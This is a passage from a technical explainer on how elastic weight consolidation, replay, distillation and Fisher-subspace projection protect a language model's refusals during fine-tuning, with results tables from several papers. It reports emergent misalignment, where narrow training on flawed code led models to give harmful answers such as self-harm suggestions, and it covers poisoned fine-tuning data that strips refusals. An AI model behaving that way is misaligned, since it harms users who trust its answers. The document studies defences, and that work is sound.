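With 10,000 safety examples and 5,000 new ones, the strength c would be 2. In practice, researchers tune c, because the scale of a Fisher estimate depends heavily on how they compute it. *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tries strengths from 0.01 to 10. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) fine-tunes language models and tries strengths from 1,000 to 40,000.

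A single parameter shows how the penalty works. Suppose its old value is 0, the new task wants it to be 1, and the new loss is ½(θ − 1)², which has a curvature of 1. Adding the penalty ½cFθ² and setting the slope to zero gives

θ = 1 / (1 + cF).

At strength 1, the parameter settles at 0.2 if F = 4, which is close to its old value, and at 0.99 if F = 0.01, which leaves it almost unconstrained. At strength 100, the values are about 0.0025 and 0.5, so even the unimportant parameter covers only half the distance. At strength 0.01, they are about 0.96 and 0.9999, and the penalty protects almost nothing. The pull towards the old value is zero at the start and grows with distance, so even a parameter with high Fisher information can still move under EWC if the pull from the new data is strong enough.

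### The procedure

1. Choose the safety data. They determine which behaviour the penalty protects.
2. Estimate the diagonal Fisher on these data at the aligned checkpoint, before fine-tuning starts.
3. Store the estimate and a copy of the old parameters.
4. Fine-tune on the new task with the penalty, once for each of several strengths.
5. Measure the attack success rate (ASR), performance on the new task, and how often the model refuses harmless requests. Choose a strength using all three.

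The last measurement guards against choosing a model that refuses everything. The first step lets EWC protect behaviour other than refusal. For example, *Act on What You See* (2026) trains a robot's control model first to behave appropriately around people, and then to slow down or stop before a collision. The second stage could overwrite the social behaviour, so it includes an EWC penalty with Fisher values computed on camera frames from safe situations.

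The Fisher information is computed only once. *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity* uses 2,000 examples, processed one at a time, and *Pretraining Data Scale* uses 100 batches. The old parameter values and their Fisher values must also be stored, which takes 28 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes per number.

With LoRA, the penalty needs fewer Fisher values because it covers only the small matrices B and A, but these values are unreliable if estimated on a new adapter. Training usually starts with B at zero, so that BA is zero and the model begins unchanged. The gradient for A is the gradient for the full weight matrix multiplied by the transpose of B, so it and the Fisher values for A are also zero. The values for B are nonzero, but they depend on the random numbers in A. An engineer can avoid this by continuing to train the adapter that learned the refusals,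 or by estimating the Fisher for the full weight matrix and penalising the entries of BA.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, describe a related problem with some training schemes that merge each finished adapter into the model and start a new one, while the stored importance values stay attached to the same rows and columns. Suppose the correction is a single product ba, with a = 2 when the engineer measures the Fisher information of b. If a is 0.5 in the new adapter, changing b has a quarter of its former effect on the weight. The Fisher information of b should therefore be 16 times smaller, but the penalty still uses the old value.

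### EWC on a model trained to refuse

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared EWC with other continual-learning methods for preserving refusals. They first trained Meta's LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts with detailed refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They then used LoRA to fine-tune it on one of three harmless datasets: 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews labelled by sentiment, or 10,000 Python programming tasks. They averaged the ASR over three collections of harmful prompts and used another language model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to judge the replies, which is more reliable than counting refusal phrases.

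Three of the methods use stored safety examples during fine-tuning, equal in number to 5% of the new data:

- Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores safety prompts with the raw scores that the aligned model gave to each possible token, and penalises the squared difference between these and the current scores.
- A-GEM compares each training step with the gradient on the stored examples. If the step would increase the loss on them, it removes the conflicting part.
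- Refresh Learning mixes the stored examples into training and precedes each update with a small unlearning step, scaled by the inverse Fisher matrix.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a form of distillation, uses no safety data. It penalises the squared distance between the final hidden states of the aligned and current models on the customer's data. These states are the internal numbers from which a model computes its output. MagMax merges models after training. The table gives the ASR followed by task performance, both in per cent. Task performance is accuracy for mathematics and sentiment, and pass@1 (the share of problems solved at the first attempt) for code.

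| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF (distillation) | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| MagMax (merging) | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| DER (stored outputs) | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
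| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |

EWC reduced the ASR on all three tasks, but it was the weakest method on mathematics, where the model still answered almost half of the harmful prompts. On code it cut the ASR by more than four fifths, but the model solved fewer than half as many problems as after plain fine-tuning. EWC came close to the best methods only on sentiment data, where plain fine-tuning did little damage, and it still lowered accuracy by three points.

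These results have at least three possible explanations. The Fisher values may have protected the wrong parameters, the penalty may have had the wrong strength, or training on safety examples may simply work better than any summary of them. Alssum and colleagues give the EWC formula but don't report how they estimated the Fisher information or chose the penalty's strength, and they don't compare EWC with a penalty that has no Fisher weights.

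The pattern across tasks suggests that the poor results were at least partly due to the penalty's strength. On mathematics, EWC lowered accuracy by only one point and left the ASR high, as expected from a weak penalty. On code, it blocked much of the learning, which is consistent with a penalty that was too strong. Setting the strength separately for each task would probably have given better results on both.

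But the choice of penalty strength is unlikely to explain the whole gap. On code, EWC had a higher ASR and a lower pass@1 than LwF, A-GEM, DER and Refresh Learning. Weakening the penalty should raise pass@1, but it should also raise the ASR above 8.7%, which is already more than 17 times the figure for DER. Strengthening it should lower pass@1 further. Unless changing the penalty has the opposite of these expected effects, no strength would make this version of EWC competitive on code. On mathematics, a stronger penalty could have cut the ASR substantially before accuracy fell to DER's level, so EWC might be competitive there with better tuning.

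### What the Fisher weights add

A fair test of the Fisher weights compares EWC with the same penalty with every Fᵢ set to 1. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) notes that this turns EWC into an ordinary L2 penalty, and uses both to limit forgetting while fine-tuning models to correct biases. The L2 penalty pulls each parameter towards its old value, whereas weight decay pulls it towards zero. In the one-parameter example, an L2 penalty of strength 1 stops both parameters at 0.5. EWC improves on the L2 penalty only if the parameters it leaves free are useful for the new task and unimportant for the old one. The strength of each penalty must also be tuned separately, as in *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity*, because the same value has a different effect in each formula.

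Pang and colleagues made this comparison on three Llama models and Mistral-7B, all fine-tuned with LoRA on mathematics problems. They measured how much commonsense reasoning the models kept, not how often they refused harmful requests. The table shows averages over the four models. The last two rows are for a different approach that adds no penalty and gives adapters to only some layers.

| Method | Mathematics | Commonsense reasoning |
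|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| LoRA in every layer | 59.3 | 33.0 |
| LoRA with L2 penalty | 57.5 | 38.2 |
| LoRA with EWC | 58.7 | 36.9 |
| LoRA in random layers | 59.2 | 37.9 |
| LoRA in selected layers | 60.0 | 42.7 |

The L2 penalty preserved 1.3 points more commonsense reasoning than EWC but 1.2 points less mathematics. The two methods could easily be making the same trade-off at different penalty strengths, which the paper doesn't report. When the models learned to write code instead, EWC was ahead on both averages, but by less than a point. If the Fisher values had identified the parameters behind commonsense reasoning with any precision, EWC should have had a clearer advantage.

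Adapting a random subset of layers also did slightly better than EWC on both averages, without any Fisher estimate or penalty. Much of the benefit of protecting parameters may therefore come from changing less of the model, regardless of which part changes.

The selected layers did better still. Pang and colleagues choose them by running 100 problems from the new task through the model and measuring the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output. They put adapters only in layers where the similarity is below 0.85, meaning layers that change their input substantially. These layers also tend to have high empirical Fisher information on the new task, with rank correlations between similarity and Fisher score of −0.76 to −0.91. Whereas EWC protects parameters that matter for the model's existing abilities, this method therefore favours those that matter for the new task, and it doesn't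 check whether the chosen layers also matter for the existing abilities.

Adapting the selected layers preserved between 1.4 and 7.7 points more commonsense reasoning than adapting random layers, depending on the model. On Llama-3.2-3B, most of the improvement came from adapting fewer layers. The commonsense score was 43.8 with adapters on every layer, 56.7 with random layers and 58.1 with selected ones. Llama-3-8B scored 32.0 before fine-tuning but 61.7 after learning to write code, so these tests probably measure partly whether a model answers in the expected format. The experiments didn't test whether layer selection preserves refusals.

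### Safety examples and penalties on outputs

The third explanation for the weak results in *Unforgotten Safety* was that direct access to safety examples works better. All three methods that stored examples kept the ASR at 1.6% or below. But LwF kept it below 5% without any safety data, so access to examples can't be the only thing that matters. LwF and DER also differ from EWC because they penalise changes in the model's hidden states or outputs, so parameters can change by any amount without penalty if these stay the same.

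DER and EWC are closely related. For a small parameter step d, the raw scores change by Jd, where J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters. DER's penalty is proportional to dᵀE[JᵀJ]d, with the average taken over the stored examples. The Fisher matrix for a single token is E[JᵀSJ], where S depends on the model's output probabilities. DER's penalty is therefore much like that of full-matrix EWC, but without S. DER also needs no diagonal approximation, and because it recomputes the scores throughout training, it stays accurate when the parameters move far.

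Leaving out S may matter a good deal for refusals, because S is close to zero when the model is confident, which causes the small importance values that Liu and Chang describe. In the yes-or-no model, let "yes" stand for refusing. Under the quadratic Fisher rule, the penalty for a fall from p = 0.999 to p = 0.5 is only 0.024, while the penalty for a shift of 1 in t on a prompt where the model is undecided is 0.125. The squared differences that DER penalises are about 48 for the fall and 1 for the shift. DER therefore penalises the loss of a confident refusal about 48 times as much as the small shift, while EWC penalises it only a fifth as much. None of these studies measured how much of the gap between the two methods this explains, but it would affect even a well-tuned EWC penalty.

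Refresh Learning, which had the lowest ASR on all three tasks, also uses the Fisher matrix. Its unlearning step multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix on the safety task, so parameters with low Fisher information move furthest. The results can't show whether the Fisher matrix contributed to the low ASR, because they don't include a version that replays the same examples without this step.

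Alssum and colleagues then mixed harmful examples into the new data, but they tested only DER, A-GEM and LwF from the first comparison, so EWC's performance on poisoned data is unknown. When 10% of the data was harmful, plain fine-tuning gave an ASR between 77% and 87%, compared with 1.7% to 5.9% for DER and 6.8% to 16.6% for A-GEM. On mathematics data with 30% harmful examples, the ASR with DER was still only 4.8%.

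LwF failed in this harder test. Its ASR on mathematics data was 2.7% with 10% harmful examples, but 55.6% with 20%. The 10% result may be unreliable, because five of LwF's six main figures for ASR and task performance at that level are identical to those for clean data, which could be a copying error. EWC would probably struggle with poisoned data too. Harmless data disturb refusals only as a side effect, but harmful examples directly train the model not to refuse, and EWC's penalty only sets a compromise between the old parameter values and the new ones.

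Replaying safety examples made the models refuse harmless requests more often. On prompts that look harmful but aren't, models trained with DER refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of the time after poisoned fine-tuning, and those trained with LwF between 1.4% and 3.0%. Alssum and colleagues didn't run this test on EWC either. But DER needed little data. Cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised its ASR on poisoned mathematics data only from 2.3% to 3.5%. This weakens one of the main arguments for EWC, that it avoids storing old data, because a company with enough safety data to estimate the Fisher information can usually keep 50 examples.

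Zhang and colleagues found a similar order when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another. They used three collections: random strings of symbols, invented facts, and real facts that the model didn't already know. They tested an online version of EWC, which adds the Fisher values from each task to a running total and measures movement from the most recent parameters. The table gives the percentage of all answers that the model still remembered after the last task. Here, the model generated the replayed examples itself.

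| Method | Symbols | Invented facts | Real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Online EWC | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Distillation | 3.3 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Replay | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

None of these methods retained much by itself. Zhang and colleagues searched over settings for replay and distillation but fixed EWC's strength at 1,000, so EWC may have been at a disadvantage here as well. The model also learned less with EWC on two of the three collections. Right after training on each set of invented facts, it answered 89.2% of the questions correctly with EWC and 96.0% without it. For symbols, the figures were 86.0% and 97.4%, though the EWC result varied widely between runs.

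Penalties on parameters were more useful when combined with replay. Synaptic Intelligence uses a penalty with the same quadratic form as EWC's, but estimates importance from how much each parameter helped reduce the loss during training. Adding it to replay raised retention from 7.5% to 15.5% on invented facts and from 12.5% to 19.8% on real ones. If the same holds for refusals, adding EWC to replay may be worth testing. Neither Zhang and colleagues' main comparison nor *Unforgotten Safety* combines EWC with replay.

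*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining only the weights or only the activations (the numbers passed between layers) doesn't prevent the loss of safety, and proposes constraining both. LwF's results on harmless data show that constraining activations can be enough when the data doesn't discourage refusals, but its failure on poisoned data supports the paper's argument.

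### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can also cause emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour across many subjects. Researchers first reported it in 2025, in models they had trained to write code with hidden security flaws. Some of these models then gave harmful answers, including suggestions of self-harm, to everyday questions unrelated to code. One partial explanation is that the narrow training makes the model forget its earlier alignment, which is the kind of damage EWC aims to prevent.

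*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences that a company could apply while fine-tuning a model for a customer, but not EWC or any other penalty weighted by Fisher information. The method closest to EWC adds the KL divergence between the original and current models to the loss. It computes the exact divergence on the customer's data, whereas EWC's penalty approximates a KL divergence on safety prompts. A second penalty, LDIFS, uses the squared distance between the two models' activations, much like LwF but at several layers.

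One of the other defences adds a persona vector, a direction associated with "evil" behaviour, to the model's activations during training, so that the model can fit the bad examples without its parameters shifting towards that behaviour. Inoculation prompting does something similar by instructing the model to be malicious. Interleaving mixes in ordinary, harmless examples equal to 5% of the data. An improved version selects examples to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

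Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. A language model judged the answers to 24 open-ended questions, which measure broad misalignment, and to questions from the training subject, which measure narrow misalignment. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over the four datasets. A high narrow figure means the model learned what the data taught. The researchers treat this as desirable here because they want a defence that doesn't interfere with customers' training.

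| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 35.5 |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty prevented most of the broad misalignment but almost halved the narrow learning. It also failed on a harmless task that required unfamiliar behaviour. When the researchers changed the meanings of the arithmetic operators, plain fine-tuning reached between 30% and 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached 1% or less. But on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without. Computing the divergence on safety prompts might avoid the arithmetic failure, because the model could then change its arithmetic freely as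 long as its answers to those prompts stayed the same. EWC approximates this penalty on safety prompts, and DER comes close to it by using stored outputs.

LDIFS changed neither figure much, which suggests the penalty was too weak at the chosen setting to constrain the model at all. Selected interleaving gave the best balance, again by adding examples to the training data. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

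To test EWC against emergent misalignment, the Fisher information would have to be estimated on good answers to ordinary questions as well as on harmful prompts. Harmful prompts would identify parameters involved in refusals, but emergent misalignment appears in answers to ordinary questions. The test would also have to distinguish protection from slower learning, which could be done by comparing methods at the same training loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that in most cases broad misalignment increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell. When they varied the learning-rate schedule on one dataset, no run was meaningfully better aligned than another at a similar or lower loss. A penalty that only slowed training would therefore seem to reduce misalignment.

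## Keeping fine-tuning out of sensitive directions

EWC penalizes changes to each parameter separately, but a model's outputs depend on combinations of parameters. Several newer methods therefore protect directions in parameter space instead. They assume that a few directions, which span the sensitive subspace, account for most of the Fisher information on safety data. This would leave all the other directions free for new learning.

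To find this subspace, an engineer estimates the Fisher matrix F on safety data, usually one layer at a time, and takes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If V is the matrix whose columns are these eigenvectors, multiplying a vector by P = VVᵀ keeps only its component in the sensitive subspace. A training method can penalise this component of the total update d by adding a multiple of (Pd)ᵀF(Pd) to the loss, or it can subtract each gradient's component in the subspace before updating the parameters. Even one layer's Fisher matrix can be too large to store, but an estimate from 500 examples has at most 500 nonzero eigenvalues. The engineer can recover their eigenvectors from the 500 × 500 matrix of inner products between the examples' gradients.

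For the matrix F = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] from the discussion of the diagonal, the model's output is most sensitive to changes along the leading eigenvector, which points along (1, 1). If the new task calls for a step of (0.3, 0.1), the part along this eigenvector is (0.2, 0.2) and the remainder is (0.1, −0.1). The quadratic rule gives a KL divergence of 0.077 for the whole step and 0.001 for the remainder, which still changes both parameters.

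Experiments in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the choice of directions matters in practice. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a new task and averaged its safety results over four kinds of attack, where lower numbers are safer. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 53.8. Freezing the 10% of parameters that seemed most relevant to safety gave 34.0, and freezing 50% gave 18.4. When they first rewrote the weight matrices in new coordinates, freezing 10% gave 14.7. The new coordinates follow the main directions of each layer's inputs on safety data, which are the eigenvectors of the matrix A in K-FAC. The method therefore uses half of EK-FAC's change of coordinates, but it ranks the new coefficients by the size of their gradients and never computes a Fisher matrix.

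### Penalising movement in the subspace

*AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on the sensitive part of each LoRA update. The method estimates an empirical Fisher matrix for each layer and keeps its leading eigenvectors. In most layers, 32 of these capture over 85% of the total. It uses them to split the update into a sensitive part and a remainder, then applies a Fisher-weighted penalty to the sensitive part and a separate penalty, meant to stabilise learning, to the remainder. Two further "collision" penalties discourage overlap between the parts. The method recomputes these eigenvectors every 1,000 steps, in training runs of 5,000 to 8,000 steps.

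The paper's main result is up to 50% less "alignment drift" than with standard fine-tuning. Whether Fisher information on safety data explains this reduction depends on which data was used to compute the matrix, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The main text defines the matrix using gradients of the task loss, meaning the loss on the new task. A later question-and-answer section refers to "held-out task-aligned samples", while the appendix on estimation refers to "alignment-sensitive tokens".

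If the matrix came from the new task, its leading eigenvectors are the directions that most affect performance on that task. Suppose the Fisher information in two directions is 9 and 0.1 on the new task, but 0.1 and 9 on harmful prompts. The penalty would then restrict learning in the first direction and fail to protect refusals in the second. It could still reduce drift, either because the two sets of directions overlap or because it slows all learning. If the matrix came from safety data, the method is close to EWC with a better approximation than the diagonal. An engineer reproducing the result has to choose between these two methods.

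Das and colleagues tested whether their directions affect refusals by moving the model along individual eigenvectors. Moving it along those with larger eigenvalues caused larger drops in refusals. Whichever data they used, this is evidence that refusals are sensitive to these directions, but it doesn't show that the directions are specific to refusals.

The reported figures are also inconsistent. DriftCheck, the paper's own benchmark, contains 5,000 unsafe prompts and 5,000 harmless ones, mostly simple factual questions. The original model refused 91.3% of the unsafe prompts. After fine-tuning on summarisation, it refused 71.4% with plain LoRA and 92.3% with AlignGuard-LoRA. The paper describes this as a 50% reduction in drift, but AlignGuard-LoRA raised the refusal rate by one point, while plain LoRA lowered it by 19.9 points. The paper's drift score also counts changes in toxicity, but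 toxicity reportedly stayed close to its original level with AlignGuard-LoRA, so that doesn't explain the discrepancy.

One of the collision penalties is the squared cosine of the angle between the two parts of the update. A projection always makes these parts perpendicular, as the paper's appendix notes, so the penalty is always zero and cannot affect training. Yet the paper reports that removing it increased drift by 11.4%. Either the code differs from the formula or the comparison measured something else.

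Removing the Fisher penalty increased drift by 17.2%, which suggests that some penalty helps. Testing whether the Fisher weights matter would again require a comparison with an unweighted penalty, or with directions from unrelated data. All the safety results come from one model, which the paper calls "LLaMA 3 (7B)". The 50% figure is therefore weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere.

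### Removing the subspace from the gradient

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, remove sensitive directions from the gradient and test the result on models that learn several subjects in succession. For each subject, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate the empirical Fisher matrix of each layer's LoRA parameters on 500 examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The examples include harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers.
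2. Keep the leading eigenvectors that account for 90% of the total. About eight per layer are enough, in a space that has 131,072 dimensions for one common type of layer.
3. During training, subtract the sensitive part of the new task's gradient. An adaptive version leaves some of it in for layers with little Fisher information.
4. Add a small penalty on the KL divergence between the previous and current models' outputs on the safety examples.
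5. After training, measure refusals on 200 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. If the refusal rate is more than 5% below its original value, train for another 200 steps on safety examples and the current subject together.
6. Estimate the subspace again and merge it with the old one.

They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score is the average of three percentages: refusals on HarmBench, truthfulness on a test of common misconceptions, and 100 minus a measure of social bias. The paper doesn't report the three separately. The table gives averages over five runs. SafeGrad, an earlier method, removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with a safety gradient.

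| Method | Safety score | Performance on the three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Mixing in 10% safety data | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| Strict projection alone | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Adaptive projection alone | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| SafeAnchor without re-estimation | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| Full SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

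Strict projection alone provides 36.0 of the 41.6 points that SafeAnchor gains over plain LoRA, so most of the benefit comes from the Fisher directions rather than the additional safety training. Results on Mistral-7B-Instruct are similar, with safety scores of 82.6 for SafeAnchor and 39.2 for plain LoRA. SafeAnchor also keeps 78.4% of refusals under a short automated attack that adds adversarial text to the prompt, compared with 54.6% for SafeGrad.

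The baselines may be weaker than they could be. Guo and colleagues don't report the strength of EWC's penalty. They also don't test Dark Experience Replay, which almost fully preserved refusals in *Unforgotten Safety*, though after training on only one new task.

The adaptive version, which lets some of the sensitive part back into the gradient, raised performance on the new subjects by 2.5 points and the safety score by 2.8. The safety gain is surprising because letting that part back in should make the model less safe. One possible reason is that strict projection blocks movement both ways along each sensitive direction, including steps that would strengthen refusals. A-GEM avoids this problem because it leaves such steps unchanged.

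The adaptive version also depends on how the Fisher matrix is computed. It keeps a share 1 − 0.5T of the sensitive part, where T is the sum of the layer's eigenvalues, so it keeps 75% at T = 0.5 and nothing at T = 2 or more. Adding the gradients of a response's tokens instead of averaging them can make T many times larger and turn adaptive projection into strict projection, even though the model hasn't changed.

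The optimiser can also push an update back into a sensitive direction. The paper's algorithm subtracts the projected gradient directly from the parameters, but its listed settings include AdamW, a version of Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. If the sensitive direction is (1, 1), a projected gradient of (1, −1) has no component in that direction. But if the typical sizes are 1 and 0.5, Adam turns it into (1, −2), which has a sensitive component of (−0.5, −0.5). Projecting the finished step instead of the gradient avoids this.

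The paper compares the geometry of its subspaces with that of random ones, but doesn't test removing random directions during training. Sensitive subspaces before and after training on a subject had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.87, compared with 0.006 for random subspaces. Removing random directions would probably give the same results as plain LoRA, because eight random directions out of 131,072 contain on average only 0.006% of a gradient's squared length. A harder test would remove the leading Fisher directions on ordinary text. If that preserved safety equally well, the benefit would come from protecting sensitive directions in general. This is plausible given other evidence that safety subspaces are not distinct from those for general ability.

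The prompts that trigger extra safety training and the prompts in the final test both come from HarmBench, and the paper doesn't say whether they overlap. Any overlap would have a limited effect, because monitoring and the extra training add only 1.5 points. The method defines the trigger threshold using the refusal rate, but the appendix calculates it from 91.4, the original composite score.

The scores over time contain a more obvious error. In the appendix, SafeAnchor's average score across the three subjects is 61.4 after training on medicine, after law and after programming, and plain LoRA's is 62.7 all three times. A model trained only on medicine should not already have its final average across all three subjects, so the final figures were probably copied into the earlier columns. This doesn't undermine the final comparison, but it means the table can't show how quickly SafeAnchor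 learns.

### Drift into the subspace

Springer and colleagues offer an explanation for why harmless fine-tuning damages safety even though few directions matter for it. A random update would have only about k/n of its squared length in a sensitive subspace with k of the n dimensions, so the observed damage suggests that updates are not random. The new task's gradient may have a component in the subspace from the start, in which case movement in the subspace grows in proportion to training time t and the safety loss grows as t². Springer and colleagues argue that damage can also occur when the initial gradient avoids the subspace.

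Besides the idealised aligned model described earlier, their analysis assumes that the parameters follow the gradient of the new loss L continuously, without random batches or an optimiser such as Adam. H is the Hessian of L, and P projects onto the sensitive subspace at the starting parameters. The paper's Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** The leading eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix are all at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε.
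- **Initial orthogonality:** The sensitive part of the first gradient, P∇L, has length at most ε.
- **Curvature coupling:** The vector F^½PH∇L has length at least γ, the coupling strength.

The third part describes how the path bends. The parameters change at the rate −∇L, and as they move, the gradient changes too. Differentiating once more gives an acceleration of H∇L, so for small t,

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t∇L + ½t²H∇L + terms of order t³.

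Multiplying by F^½P keeps the sensitive part and weights it by its effect on the outputs. The first term then has length at most √λₘₐₓ εt, where λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue, and the second has length at least ½γt². This gives the drift bound:

‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ(0))‖ ≥ ½γt² − √λₘₐₓ εt − terms of order t³.

The safety loss is about half the square of this length. If the initial overlap ε is negligible, it is therefore at least about

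½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16, or by 4 if the gradient points in a sensitive direction from the start. Springer and colleagues use this to explain why safety can seem stable for several steps and then collapse. Their formal statement includes an extra factor of λ, but their proof doesn't, because γ already includes the Fisher matrix.

They call the damage "structurally inevitable", but the claim applies only to models and tasks that satisfy all three parts of the condition. If H∇L has no sensitive part, γ is zero and the bound does not imply any damage. They don't measure γ for any model or test whether the loss grows as t⁴, and they describe the curvature calculation this requires as computationally prohibitive. Measuring γ should still be feasible, because the condition needs only the product H∇L, which an engineer can approximate by computing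 the gradient at two nearby points and dividing the difference by the distance between them.

The proof also has a gap, because its formula for the safety loss ignores terms of order t³, which are larger than t⁴ when t is small. These terms can cancel the predicted damage even when the whole condition holds. One example is a model that answers "yes" with probability sigmoid(b − a²) and is fine-tuned on the loss −a − 2ab, starting at a = b = 0, where only b affects the output. The first gradient changes only a, and the coupling strength is 1, so the predicted KL divergence is t⁴/8, or 0.0078 at t = 0.5. By then a is 0.588 and b is 0.272. The parameters have moved in the sensitive direction as predicted, but the actual KL divergence is 0.0007 because the effects of a and b almost cancel.

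### Why a fixed projection can fail

The drift bound applies to training without protection. If a method removes the sensitive part of every step, the parameters never move along the original sensitive directions, however large γ is. A fixed projection can still fail, because the sensitive directions change as the parameters move.

In the same example, suppose an engineer measures the Fisher matrix at the start and blocks all changes to b. At t = 0.5, b is still 0 and a is 0.5, so b − a² is −0.25 and the KL divergence is 0.0078, more than eleven times the damage done without any protection. The output is now equally sensitive to a and b, so the sensitive direction has rotated by 45 degrees, but the projection still protects only b. Springer and colleagues discuss rotation in an appendix, where their t⁴ result holds only if the coupling strength exceeds a constant that depends on how fast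 the subspace rotates.

Because the sensitive subspace can shift during training, it may help to re-estimate it along the way. In the SafeAnchor experiments, the average cosine similarity between the subspaces before and after training was 0.91 for the first subject and 0.82 for all three subjects together, so the subspace rotated noticeably but remained recognisable. Skipping re-estimation lowered the final safety score from 85.2 to 80.1, which is consistent with a fixed subspace becoming outdated.

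This only partly solves the problem. Guo and colleagues update the subspace between subjects, so it stays fixed for about 940 training steps at a time. When an old and a new direction are close together, their merging step also tends to replace both with one direction between them, so neither keeps full protection. The safety score still fell by about two points per subject, and after they added finance and science it was 81.6, compared with 24.9 for plain LoRA.

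SafeAnchor's penalty on output changes addresses rotation more directly, because it compares the models' current answers without relying on a stored subspace. Adding it to adaptive projection raised the safety score by 1.3 points. In the example, such a penalty would apply to any change in b − a², whichever parameter caused it.

### Predicting damage from the overlap

If sensitive directions explain the loss of safety, the overlap between an update and those directions should predict how harmful a fine-tuned model becomes. Springer and colleagues tested this on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, with seven datasets. They estimated a Fisher matrix F for each weight matrix from 100 safe responses in BeaverTails, using a random projection to 4,096 dimensions. Their overlap score is dᵀFd, where d is the weight change after the same projection.

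Another language model rated each fine-tuned model's answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average ratings, which were compared with the overlap scores. "Selected instructions" are 100 ordinary-looking examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful data, chosen using a different model.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
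|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Selected instructions | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

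The paper states that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but Llama's harmfulness rating didn't rise after LoRA fine-tuning on summaries or mathematics. Either these cases don't meet the instability condition or the damage was too small to measure.

In full fine-tuning, the overlap score mostly separated the harmful and bad-advice datasets from the benign ones. The exception was the selected instructions, which scored like benign data even though Llama's harmfulness rating rose to 3.70. A warning would be most useful here, because a person reading the examples would see nothing wrong with them. Springer and colleagues suggest that the variety of the instructions or noise from the random projection may be responsible. Projecting to 4,096 dimensions typically changes the inner product of two vectors by about 1.6% of the product of their lengths, which could hide a small but important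 overlap.

The score also mixes the direction of an update with its size. Doubling every weight change quadruples the score, so a dataset that moves the model further will look more dangerous. Comparing the score with the squared length of the update alone would show how much the Fisher matrix adds. The paper presents the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but calculating it requires the weight changes from a completed fine-tuning run. By then, a developer can also test the model's refusals directly.

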